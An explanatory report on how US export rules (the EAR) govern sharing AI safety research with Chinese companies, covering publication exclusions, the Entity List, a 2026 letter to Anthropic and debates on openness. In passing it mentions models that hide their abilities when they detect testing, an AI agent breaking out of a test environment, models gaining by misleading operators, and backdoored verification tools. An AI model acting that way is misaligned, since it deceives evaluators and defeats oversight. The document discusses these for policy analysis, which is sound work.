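# What US export rules let AI safety researchers share with Chinese companies

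## How US export rules treat information

The United States controls exports of civilian goods, software and know-how through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), found in title 15, parts 730 to 774, of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations are best known for keeping advanced chips out of China, but they also cover information. Sharing a design document or source code, or talking to an engineer on a video call, can legally be an export, just as shipping equipment can.

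AI safety research is work to find out whether AI systems behave dangerously and to make them less likely to do so. Almost everything it produces is information, such as papers, test programs, datasets, written procedures, and accounts of what went wrong. Chinese companies are an obvious audience for it. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in the National Law Review, reports that US government evaluators in mid-2026 put the leading Chinese models about six to eight months behind American ones. Whether an American may share a particular piece of safety work with a Chinese company depends on a few legal questions, which this section covers in order, based on the rules as of December 2026. Anyone planning an actual transfer needs a lawyer, because small factual differences can change the answers.

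*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the EAR as one of three parallel systems. The Treasury Department runs economic sanctions, the State Department controls weapons and military know-how, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, which are civilian items that also have military or similar uses. Commercial AI falls mostly under Commerce. The 2018 Act also requires the government to keep identifying and controlling "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Neither Congress nor the administration had defined those terms as of 2024, according to *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* by Wolf (2024), who ran export administration at Commerce under President Obama. The lack of definitions gives the government considerable discretion over AI, some of which it used in June 2026.

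### Whether the information is "technology" or "software"

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.1 Introduction*, a person whose item and activity both fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) has no obligations under them. The EAR divide items into commodities (physical things), software and technology. Safety researchers rarely ship physical things, so the definitions of software and technology matter most to them.

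Software means computer programs fixed in a tangible medium. It includes source code, which people write and read, and object code, which machines run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the regulations, defines technology more narrowly than everyday usage does, as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. Such information counts as technology in any form, including a formula, a manual or a spoken explanation.

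Information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated this in a note that it added with its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). One commenter welcomed the note and nobody objected. The note is still in the bureau's copy of section 734.3, and its only exception is for the separate rules on foreign boycotts.

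The note matters a great deal for safety work. A manager at an American AI company might explain to a counterpart in Beijing how her company decides to release a model: which committee sees the test results, who can veto a launch, and when the company tells the government about an incident. Nobody needs this information to build, run or repair an AI model. The same is true of an argument about whether governments should license large training runs. Such conversations usually fall outside "technology", and when they do, the EAR don't restrict who can hear them.

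By contrast, an unpublished method for changing a model's reward signal so that the model misleads its users less often is close to the centre of the definition, because it is information about how to develop a model. An evaluation program (code that puts a model through a set of tests and scores the answers) is software, so its author cannot avoid the rules by arguing that the information in it is not "necessary" for anything.

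A written testing procedure is harder to classify. *Export Controlled Technology*, a compliance page from the national physics laboratory SLAC, explains "development" as all stages before serial production, including design research, and "production" as including testing and quality assurance. On that reading, a procedure for checking a model before release is part of making it. The counterargument is that the procedure isn't "necessary" for development or production, because developers can build a model without testing it for deception, and many have. I would not expect a cautious company to rely on that argument, since the procedure will usually shape the next round of training, and then it looks like development information again.

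Documents also mix the two kinds of content. A company's safety policy may describe committees and escalation, then list the exact prompts, settings and scoring thresholds of its tests in an appendix. The main text can fall outside the definition while the appendix falls inside it. Similarly, an incident report's account of what happened can fall outside the definition while its instructions for reproducing the configuration that caused the incident fall inside it. The sender therefore has to assess each part by its content rather than rely on the document's title.

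### Whether an exclusion applies

Information that counts as technology or software is subject to the EAR based on its location or origin. Section 734.3 covers everything in the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, and some foreign-made software and technology that contains or derives from controlled American material. A researcher at an American laboratory who writes up a method therefore does not remove it from the EAR's scope by storing it on a server in Dublin.

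The same section then excludes several classes of information and software, whatever their origin. Two of these exclusions cover most safety research. The first covers published material, which roughly means material that its holder has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. The second covers material that arises from fundamental research, where the researchers ordinarily publish their results and have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. Smaller exclusions cover teaching in a university's catalogue courses, the contents of open patent applications, certain work on technical standards, and non-proprietary system descriptions.

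Material covered by these exclusions is not subject to the EAR, so the sender does not have to answer questions about the recipient under those rules. A licence or licence exception, by contrast, authorises a particular export of something that BIS controls. The exclusions therefore matter more for dealings with China than any licence or licence exception.

### Whether the item is on the control list

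Material not excluded by the first two steps needs a classification. BIS's Commerce Control List sorts items into ten categories, such as computers or sensors, and gives each entry a code. Anything subject to the EAR that has no entry on the list is classified as EAR99. It may still need a licence, but only because of the recipient, the use or an embargo.

Technology gets onto the list mainly through its connection to a listed item. Under the *General Technology Note*, a passage of the regulations reproduced by the University of Washington, the list controls technology "required" for the development, production or use of the items on it, according to the provisions in each category. The subject of the information therefore matters more than the writer's motive. Most methods for testing a chatbot's honesty are not connected to a listed item. But if the answer key to a biosecurity test explains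 how to produce a listed toxin, the key may be listed technology, even though the test is meant to stop models from giving that answer.

Few entries on the list cover AI itself. Cremean found in 2025 that American controls applied mostly to hardware, and that the few software controls targeted niche, closed models. The Biden administration made the one broad attempt to list AI models in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models (the trained numerical parameters that make a model work). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new rule on remote access to chips formally removed the entry with effect from 19 November 2026. Many compliance guides written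 between the announcement and the removal still warn about 4E091 and are out of date on that point.

Exporters ordinarily classify their own items, though they can ask BIS to do it. Under section 734.3, however, nobody may rely on a BIS classification as a finding that the item is subject to the EAR. If BIS classifies a company's evaluation program as EAR99, for example, the program could still be excluded from the EAR as published software.

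### Who receives it, where, and for what use

The recipient matters only at this stage, and only if there is an export. *§ 734.13 Export*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines an export first as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, which includes email. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so the rule affects Chinese staff in American laboratories.

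The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of either. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical access is not a release, and that a brief look at a piece of equipment does not necessarily reveal how to make it. A visitor's walk past a screen is probably not a release, but an hour with the engineer who wrote the code probably is. Someone who shares a password knowing that it will give access to controlled technology needs the same authorisation as for sending the technology itself.

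The Bureau of Industry and Security states in section 730.7 that only a relatively small percentage of exports subject to the EAR require a licence application. By default, an EAR99 item going to China does not need a licence. China is in Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, but that alone does not create a licence requirement for EAR99 information.

Three things can change the starting position.

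- **The recipient.** The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports of items subject to the EAR need a licence. Wolf's testimony describes controls of this type as generally applying to items that are otherwise unlisted or uncontrolled, so an EAR99 label gives no shelter.
- **The use.** A licence requirement also arises when the sender knows that the item is for a prohibited purpose, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so looking away does not help.
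- **A letter.** BIS can tell a single company that specified exports need a licence, without publishing a rule. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter.

Two of the use controls are unusually relevant to ordinary AI development. One covers items that the sender knows will be used to build or operate a supercomputer in China. Part 772 sets the threshold at 100 double-precision petaflops, or 200 single-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A procedure for questioning a model is not obviously information for operating the computer that runs it, but a company that sends installation notes for running its tests across a Chinese developer's cluster should check whether this control applies. The other control concerns military intelligence. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying advanced chips or computing services to train models for companies headquartered in China raises a red flag for weapons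 or military-intelligence uses. The warning covered computing power, not test methods, but it shows that BIS readily connects Chinese model training with those uses.

Few people other than trade lawyers knew of the letter power until 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the department cited the emerging-technology power in the 2018 Act and section 744.22(b) of the EAR. That section lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries including China and Russia. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at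 short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and Fable returned on 1 July with added safeguards. The National Law Review notes that none of this appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules.

Commerce's legal theory was new in two respects. It treated a model as a controlled item in its own right, apart from its weights or source code, and it treated giving people access to the model as an export. Neither step was aimed at safety research. But the public rules alone don't show everything a company needs a licence for, since a company that has received such a letter may need one to send something its competitor can send freely.

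### One method, three recipients

Suppose an American company has developed a way to test models for deception. It consists of a written procedure for setting up situations in which a model would gain by misleading its operator, a program that runs the situations and scores the replies, and notes on the settings that make the results reliable. The company has released none of it, and its researchers have accepted that the company may keep the work proprietary.

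The program is software, and on a cautious reading the procedure and the notes are technology. Neither of the main exclusions applies, because the method is unpublished and the proprietary restriction means it does not count as fundamental research. Since the company and its files are in the United States, the method is subject to the EAR. The company checks the test scenarios for anything that would teach a reader to make a listed item, finds nothing, and classifies the whole package as EAR99.

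**(a) A Chinese developer that is not on the Entity List.** Emailing the package to Hangzhou is an export to China. It ordinarily needs no licence, because the item is EAR99, the recipient is not a listed firm and the company knows of no prohibited use. This conclusion depends on those facts. If the developer says it wants the test for a system it is building for a military intelligence service, that knowledge triggers a licence requirement. If the developer says it will pass the files to a listed firm, the company is in effect in case (b).

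**(b) A listed firm.** The company now needs a licence to send the same files, even though their classification hasn't changed. It also needs one to explain the unpublished procedure on a video call, because speech can convey technology just as a document can. Describing how the company's board uses the test results still falls outside the definition of technology, but engineers will find the two topics harder to keep separate in a live meeting than on paper.

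**(c) Either recipient, after the method goes onto arXiv.** Once the company posts the procedure, notes and code on arXiv, a free public preprint server, with no restriction on passing them on, they count as published. The code could go on an equally open site instead. The rule's text expressly includes posting on public internet sites, according to *§ 734.7* on CustomsMobile, a private site's copy checked in February 2026. The material is then no longer subject to the EAR, so the company can email the paper to the unlisted developer or the listed firm without an EAR licence.

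In case (c), a document that needed a licence on Monday can go to the same listed firm, unchanged, once the company posts it publicly on Tuesday. The exclusion covers only what the company actually posted. If the paper describes the test in general terms while the scoring program stays on an internal server, the program remains an unpublished EAR99 item, and sending it to the listed firm still needs a licence. Publication on Tuesday also doesn't excuse a transfer on Monday, because the exclusion covers material that someone "has" made available to the public, which means it must already be public when it is sent.

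### What the exclusions leave in force

Information that falls outside the EAR may still be restricted by other US rules. Section 734.3 leaves defence articles to the State Department, technology related to producing special nuclear materials to the Energy Department, and embargoes to the Treasury. A safety team that tests whether a model can help with nuclear weapons may therefore have to consider the Energy Department's rules before Commerce's. Americans also may not provide services to blocked persons on the Treasury's SDN List, and a Chinese company that is absent from the Entity List may still be on the SDN List. Classified information remains under its own rules, since the EAR's definition of "published" covers only unclassified material.

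Private duties also still apply. An employee who posts her employer's confidential test suite may breach her contract and trade-secret law, even if strangers can then download the files without an EAR licence. A commenter pointed out in the 2016 rulemaking that the definition of "published" did not seem to deal with information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and replied that other laws and regulations address such cases. The receiving country's law applies too, because complying with the EAR does not relieve anyone of obligations under foreign laws (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019, introduction to part 734).

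## Three views of publication as the channel to China

The EAR don't apply to published material, so publication is the simplest lawful way for American safety teams to share information with Chinese ones. People disagree about whether this is good. Some think publication is sufficient and the government should not require licences for it. Others think it gives a competitor too much. A third group doesn't object to the papers but thinks the most useful safety information never appears in them.

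Most of the people who make these arguments were writing about slightly different subjects, such as university research in the Cold War or diplomacy with Beijing. Their reasoning applies imperfectly to AI safety papers, and a few of them support more than one position.

### Publication is enough

The US government made the classic case for open research in NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan issued in September 1985 (White House, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*). His administration believed that the Eastern Bloc was acquiring American technology for military use, and that a small but significant part of the bloc's intelligence effort targeted universities and federal laboratories. But it also held that leadership in science was part of America's economic and physical security, and that this leadership depended on researchers exchanging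 ideas freely. On that reasoning, restricting papers to protect America's lead would damage the free exchange that produces it.

The administration also had some evidence that papers weren't the main way technology was leaking. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had sponsored a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University. Corson's group concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

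The directive therefore left the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, agencies were to use classification, and to decide on it before awarding the grant or contract. This makes the government responsible for identifying sensitive projects in advance, so researchers whose projects it has not classified can plan on publishing. Under a licensing system, they would have to work out for each paper whether they needed permission. A White House (1985) statement gave the directive's goal as free and open exchange of unclassified research, for the sake of a free society and a growing economy. Scientists had fought hard for the policy, and Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed it as a milestone.

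Reagan's officials tolerated Soviet readers as a consequence of open science, but many AI safety researchers want Chinese readers, because a badly secured Chinese model can hurt people anywhere. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that sharing much of the knowledge gained from safety research often benefits every party, with little or no loss of competitive advantage. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report, including staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, and of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

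One of their examples shows how sharing could also benefit the United States. When a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, the risks spread across borders, and users can remove most safeguards fairly easily. Bengio and colleagues describe careful filtering of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove. If an American team publishes a good filtering method and a Chinese developer applies it before releasing an open model, the method protects Americans too.

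Openness also lets outsiders check the work. A Chinese engineer has little reason to trust a safety test that an American company describes but won't release. If the code is public, she can run it on her own model and look for mistakes. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that a rival could hide a backdoor in a tool for verifying compliance with agreements, and later fake compliance. It suggests developing the tool as open source, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

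Ideas also flow from China to the United States. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has remained the largest since, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. They also note that a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced the whole field. An American policy that discouraged open exchange would put some of this collaboration and research at risk.

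This position is weakest for research at private companies. NSDD-189, issued in 1985, covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do a great deal of safety work as private companies, and they decide what to release. Once they post a paper, the EAR's exclusion for published material covers it, but the directive doesn't protect their unpublished work. Its drafters warned that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked more closely together.

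Even for universities, the promise had limits. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the directive, reported that academics were relieved, but it also pointed to a loophole in the text and in the accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers that the administration could use to reassert control. The directive also expressly preserves restrictions in US statutes, and export controls are based on a statute.

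### Publication gives away too much

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, is the best statement of the opposing worry. RAND accepts that the United States has an interest in Chinese AI being safe, but objects that many techniques that make a system safer also make it more capable. It describes three ways this can happen.

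Some techniques serve both purposes directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that get higher ratings. The method works whatever the raters prefer, so an American company can use it to promote freedom and equality, and a Chinese company can use it to promote Communist Party ideology.

Other techniques can be repurposed to make models more capable. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks consists of tasks and a way to score them, and a developer can use the same tasks to train the model to attack. Bucknall and colleagues add an example from ordinary testing, in which evaluators look for prompts that bring out a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models.

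Finally, safety research can produce insights that others use to build better systems. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, largely to find evidence that it is safe to use. RAND notes that in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they need fewer resources, which helps Chinese developers who can't buy advanced American chips. In such cases, a freely published safety paper partly offsets the chip controls.

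RAND also argues that sharing a safety technique can increase risk even when the technique has no capability benefit, just as better seatbelts and brakes can encourage people to drive faster. The historical example is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American officials decided against sharing the technology with Pakistan, partly because they feared that Pakistan, more confident in its control over launches, would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. That might have increased the overall danger even though the locks would have made each weapon safer.

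The equivalent fear about China is that more controllable models would be used in more dangerous places. RAND describes how China could become a stronger competitor, put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into military systems where it might start a crisis, or have a catastrophic accident that affects other countries. All of this could happen even if the Chinese engineers who read the papers act in good faith.

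RAND grants that there is some truth in the objection that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of this themselves, so secrecy would only delay them. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

Critics who think too much reaches China through publication also object to the rules' priorities. US controls on AI have mostly covered hardware, as Cremean found in 2025, and the EAR do not restrict openly released weights because they count as published material. A Chinese company may therefore be unable to buy the chips to train a model, yet free to download an American model trained on those chips. If the controls are meant to slow Chinese AI, these critics see little sense in restricting the chips but not the models.

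That complaint is somewhat weaker now that Chinese developers are major suppliers of open models themselves. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Stopping American companies from releasing weights would not take the Chinese models off the market.

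A bigger difficulty in applying RAND's argument to papers is that RAND was discussing how the US government should engage with China. It suggested avoiding technical cooperation and concentrating on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, and it did not propose licences for publication. A company can decline to send engineers to a meeting in Beijing without cutting anyone else off, but a rule strict enough to keep a paper from Chinese readers would also keep it from most American academics and from allied governments.

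The nuclear history is also more mixed than the Pakistan episode suggests. The United States did share PAL technology with the Soviet Union, its main enemy. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidents, and that the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. RAND itself says that a lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. The case therefore supports staying in touch and checking what each technique would reveal, but it is much weaker support for a general presumption against publishing safety work.

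### Publication leaves out what matters most

Some of the most valuable safety information is hard to publish, such as a company's unreleased test questions. If developers train a model on questions that later appear in its test, its score rises without the model getting any safer. Bucknall and colleagues cite this overlap as a known problem with AI evaluations. A test can therefore lose its value once it is published. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem with models that can tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. Other developers would benefit from knowing how a team caught a model doing this, but the team may not want the details in a paper that will end up in the next model's training data.

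Publication also leaves gaps about incidents. A published account may mention that an AI agent broke out of a test environment but omit the configuration that allowed it to. Bengio and colleagues call for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, and for companies to exchange information even with competitors where that is needed. RAND makes a narrower case for talking about incidents, which is that the United States might have something to learn from Chinese experience. At the time of its commentary, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how to do it.

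MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2026 that a planned dialogue between the two governments should begin with an exchange of information about AI risks and ways of assessing and reducing them, without any expectation of an agreement. His longer-term aim is a system in which approved auditors test models from both countries for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before release. Without such assurance, he argues, each government will end up banning the other's models, which will hurt American companies that rely on cheap Chinese ones. A common system of tests would require the two sides to share more than finished papers.

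Other critics worry mainly that the law makes people afraid to share information. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) examines how AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the best experts are Canadian, British or European. Showing one of them controlled information about a pathogen is a deemed export, even in a San Francisco office. The exclusion for published material generally doesn't cover a company's confidential test results.

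Some of these exports need no licence, particularly those under the EAR to allied countries. When a company does need permission, getting it can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. The company can delay the product, use only American testers and accept a poorer test, or take a legal risk. Another rule bars Americans from supporting biological weapons work anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule plainly shouldn't cover someone who tests a model to prevent misuse, but they fear that researchers will hold back because BIS has not said so explicitly. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

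This is good evidence that export rules can get in the way of safety work, but only indirect evidence about China. The article deals mostly with people from friendly countries and with information about pathogens, much of which is on the control list, unlike most AI safety methods. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a new exemption that could be limited to people from low-risk countries, which would presumably exclude Chinese experts. No one appears to have counted the lawful conversations with Chinese companies that didn't happen because lawyers were nervous.

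The more serious weakness is that information left unpublished is often sensitive for good reason. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted safety information by how risky it would be for the British and American AI safety institutes to share it with similar institutes abroad. She recommended sharing evaluation standards, risk management standards, testing infrastructure and definitions of an AI incident by default. She placed detailed evaluation methods in a grey area because they can include techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities. She advised against sharing pre-release test results, or detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, with the whole network of institutes by default. A leaked incident report could show a thief where a company is vulnerable.

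Thurnherr designed her categories for a network that the United States had helped set up, and a Chinese competitor is a harder case. She also points out that companies may stop giving information to a safety institute if they think it will pass on their secrets, so a government that shared too freely could receive less information. People who want to exchange unpublished material need to specify which parts they mean more narrowly than "tests and incidents."

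### Which subjects rivals could work on

Two studies from 2025 try to be more specific, and they choose subjects in different ways. They are not fully independent, since Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum is a leading author of both.

Bucknall and colleagues first considered four kinds of risk from working with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival in particular catch up. It might reveal sensitive information about something other than AI, such as weaknesses in the power grid. Or it might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared tool. They then rated four areas of research against these risks.

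| Area | Advances capabilities globally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

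Verification here means confirming a claim about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a developer used for a training run. It scores well because the parties can limit it to confirming things they have already told each other, although inspectors in a data centre might see more than they should. Protocols are agreed procedures, including company safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software tools, which a rival could use for other purposes. Evaluations score worse than protocols mainly because they involve techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and tests for weapons-related risks can contain specialist knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation, but that this is no reason to avoid the other two.

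They call the ratings preliminary, and base them on argument rather than measurement. The ratings also describe cooperation, which is riskier than publication in some respects. A Chinese company that downloads an American test program gets no access to the American company's models or computers, so much of the last column doesn't apply. The two columns about capabilities matter more for published work, and no rating in them is higher than "minimal to moderate". This counts against the view that safety papers give away a great deal, though a single unusually useful paper could still be an exception.

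The ratings also pose a problem for the other side. Protocols score "minimal" throughout largely because they record what all parties already know. An exchange that transfers nothing new is safe, but it may not teach anyone much. Bucknall and colleagues say they did not study the benefits of cooperation in each area. Bengio and colleagues cite their work to support the claim that managing AI's risks is often an area of mutual interest, but it is better evidence that cooperation carries little risk than that it brings benefits.

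In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked instead for subjects on which the two countries already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, draft laws, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country says to its own people. Researchers fluent in both languages read the texts line by line and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or form of governance it discussed, which gave them 430 quotations. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled any differences by discussion.

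They found strong agreement on two risks: unreliable systems and users not knowing enough about the systems they deal with. Agreement was also strong on two approaches to governance: using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, academics and officials together. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, interpretability, model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It was weak on privacy, liability, risk assessments and the disclosure of information.

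The details behind a "moderate" rating can be discouraging. The US and China both want companies to test their models, but for different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, included hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were more concerned with whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than it would be without AI. An American test for that kind of help might therefore measure something that a Chinese company has not been asked to test for.

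Siddiqui and colleagues used these results to match subjects to forums. They recommend that governments discuss tests for national security risks and how to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and that standards bodies deal with reliability and robustness in commercial products. They also say that industry groups working on labelling AI-generated content should consider including Chinese companies, and that unofficial meetings of experts could discuss newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI.

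The findings have aged because 161 of the 189 American quotations came from executive branch documents, prominently including President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded. The study also did not formally measure how consistently its researchers applied the labels. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that talks would not necessarily do the most good on topics where the countries already share common ground. For example, two countries could agree completely on reliability while their most dangerous misunderstanding is about something else.

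### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of open science. But much of it is about factual questions, and the answers would move a reasonable person from one position towards another.

Anyone who relies on publication needs it to remove a document from the EAR completely and for every reader. If it does, a researcher doesn't have to worry about who receives the document, and a critic who wants to keep it from a Chinese military contractor has to change the rule or prevent the posting. If publication exempts less than people suppose, both its supporters and its critics overestimate its effect.

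Whether export rules restrict sharing unpublished work depends on the recipient. Unpublished EAR99 material can ordinarily go to an unlisted Chinese developer without a licence. If an American company doesn't share its private tests with such a developer, the reason is more likely to be trade secrets, caution or politics, and reforming the EAR would do little about any of these. Sharing the same material with a listed firm does require a licence, so publication makes a large legal difference. Sharing more unpublished work therefore requires a decision by the company if the recipient is unlisted, and by the government if it is listed.

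A company can plan around a strict rule if it knows what the rule covers. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 made that harder. The law firm Mayer Brown described the resulting uncertainty for cloud-computing and AI companies, and MacCarthy called the new arrangement a de facto licensing system for American models. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The episode will probably make company lawyers slower to approve technical calls with Chinese companies.

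**Does published work change what Chinese companies do?** Both the hope and the fear about publishing American safety research depend on Chinese engineers using it. Siddiqui and colleagues found American model evaluations cited in a Tencent white paper, so Chinese engineers know at least some of the work. But citing a test is much easier than delaying a product because of its result. Bengio and colleagues think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers everywhere need stronger incentives to use them. If this is also true of Chinese companies, sending them more information, published or private, won't be enough. They may also use the research selectively, adopting a training technique that makes a model more useful but skipping the test that might have stopped its release.

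## When a paper or source code counts as published

The exclusion for published material comes from section 734.7, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Published* rule. It covers unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Members of the public must be able to get the material and be free to pass it on. A company that gives its test suite to anyone who asks, but makes recipients promise to keep it private, meets only the first condition.

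The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its online Q&A that "unclassified" refers to the government's secrecy system. A company's "confidential" stamp doesn't make a file classified, but a company that uses the stamp has usually kept the file from the public.

The rule lists several ways to make material public. One is a subscription open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the material, so a journal article behind a paywall counts. Another is a library open to the public. BIS regards university libraries as open, and a library can still qualify if it checks visitors to prevent theft. In BIS's example, a doctoral thesis on controlled technology that has not been published elsewhere counts as published if readers can readily find it in the university library. It does not count if copies are kept only in a department office, although the research behind it might qualify for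 a different exclusion. Authors can also distribute material without limit at a conference that the interested public can attend, or post it on internet sites available to the public. A separate clause covers manuscripts submitted for publication.

The words "such as" introduce this list, so the routes are examples. A recorded lecture on a public video site or a message to an open mailing list can meet the general test without exactly matching a listed route. But material shared through a listed route must still meet the test. For example, a file posted on a website isn't published if the site's terms forbid readers to share it.

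### The loophole complaint

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the current definition of "published" in 2016, and several commenters on the draft thought it too generous. One said it seemed to let someone end control over a technology simply by releasing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time online. A third warned of intentional abuse. BIS replied that technology or software published under section 734.7 is not subject to the EAR, and it added no minimum period or audience.

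That reply settles the principle but leaves some unusual cases open. Suppose a researcher posts a program for one afternoon and then deletes it. She has a reasonable argument that it stays published, because she made it available to the public and nothing in the rule makes it controlled again. She may have trouble proving that she posted it, so a dated copy in a public web archive would help. The argument is weaker for an unlinked page whose address only three people know. A stranger could reach it in theory, but its owner has hardly made it available to the public.

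Posting doesn't need a licence either. BIS's position is that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question", so first putting an ordinary paper online is not a controlled export. In 2015 the State Department proposed a stricter approach for military know-how, under which material released without authorisation would not have counted as public. BIS pointed out that its own definition contained no such provision.

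BIS says that copyright isn't a restriction on dissemination for this purpose, even though almost every paper has an owner who can forbid copying. Ordinary property rights in the paper or disk that carries the information aren't a restriction either. A confidentiality agreement is, because it stops a reader from explaining the method to others even in her own words, which copyright allows.

BIS left material posted by someone other than its owner to other laws, so the export status of stolen files is unclear. If a thief puts a company's private test suite on a public website, anyone can get it, but BIS did not say that theft ends export control. An American who forwarded the files to a listed firm would be relying on a gap in the rule.

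### Price, and the old official answers

Before 2016, the price also mattered. Software and information counted as published if they were available for general distribution, either free or at a price no higher than the cost of reproducing and distributing them. *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from COGR, an association of research universities, reproduces this rule.

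The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the price limit in Supplement No. 1 to part 734, a set of official questions and answers in the regulations. In one, a consultancy sells manuals on designing and building chip plants. A manual might cost $500 to publish and sell for about $15,000. BIS answered that the price made the manuals subject to the EAR. A software seller could count overheads and a normal profit on distribution as costs, but not what it had spent developing the program. The limit did not apply to material in a public library, whatever a bookseller charged for it.

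The current definition sets no maximum price. A company could offer a safety benchmark for sale to anyone at $15,000 and it would still count as published, as long as buyers were free to pass it on, which few sellers would allow. A lawyer could argue that some limit on price survives, because BIS said its 2016 definition kept the scope of the old one. That argument is weak, because the rule now explicitly refers to people who "purchase" published information. However, BIS's guidance still requires fees for conferences and factory tours to be reasonably related to their cost.

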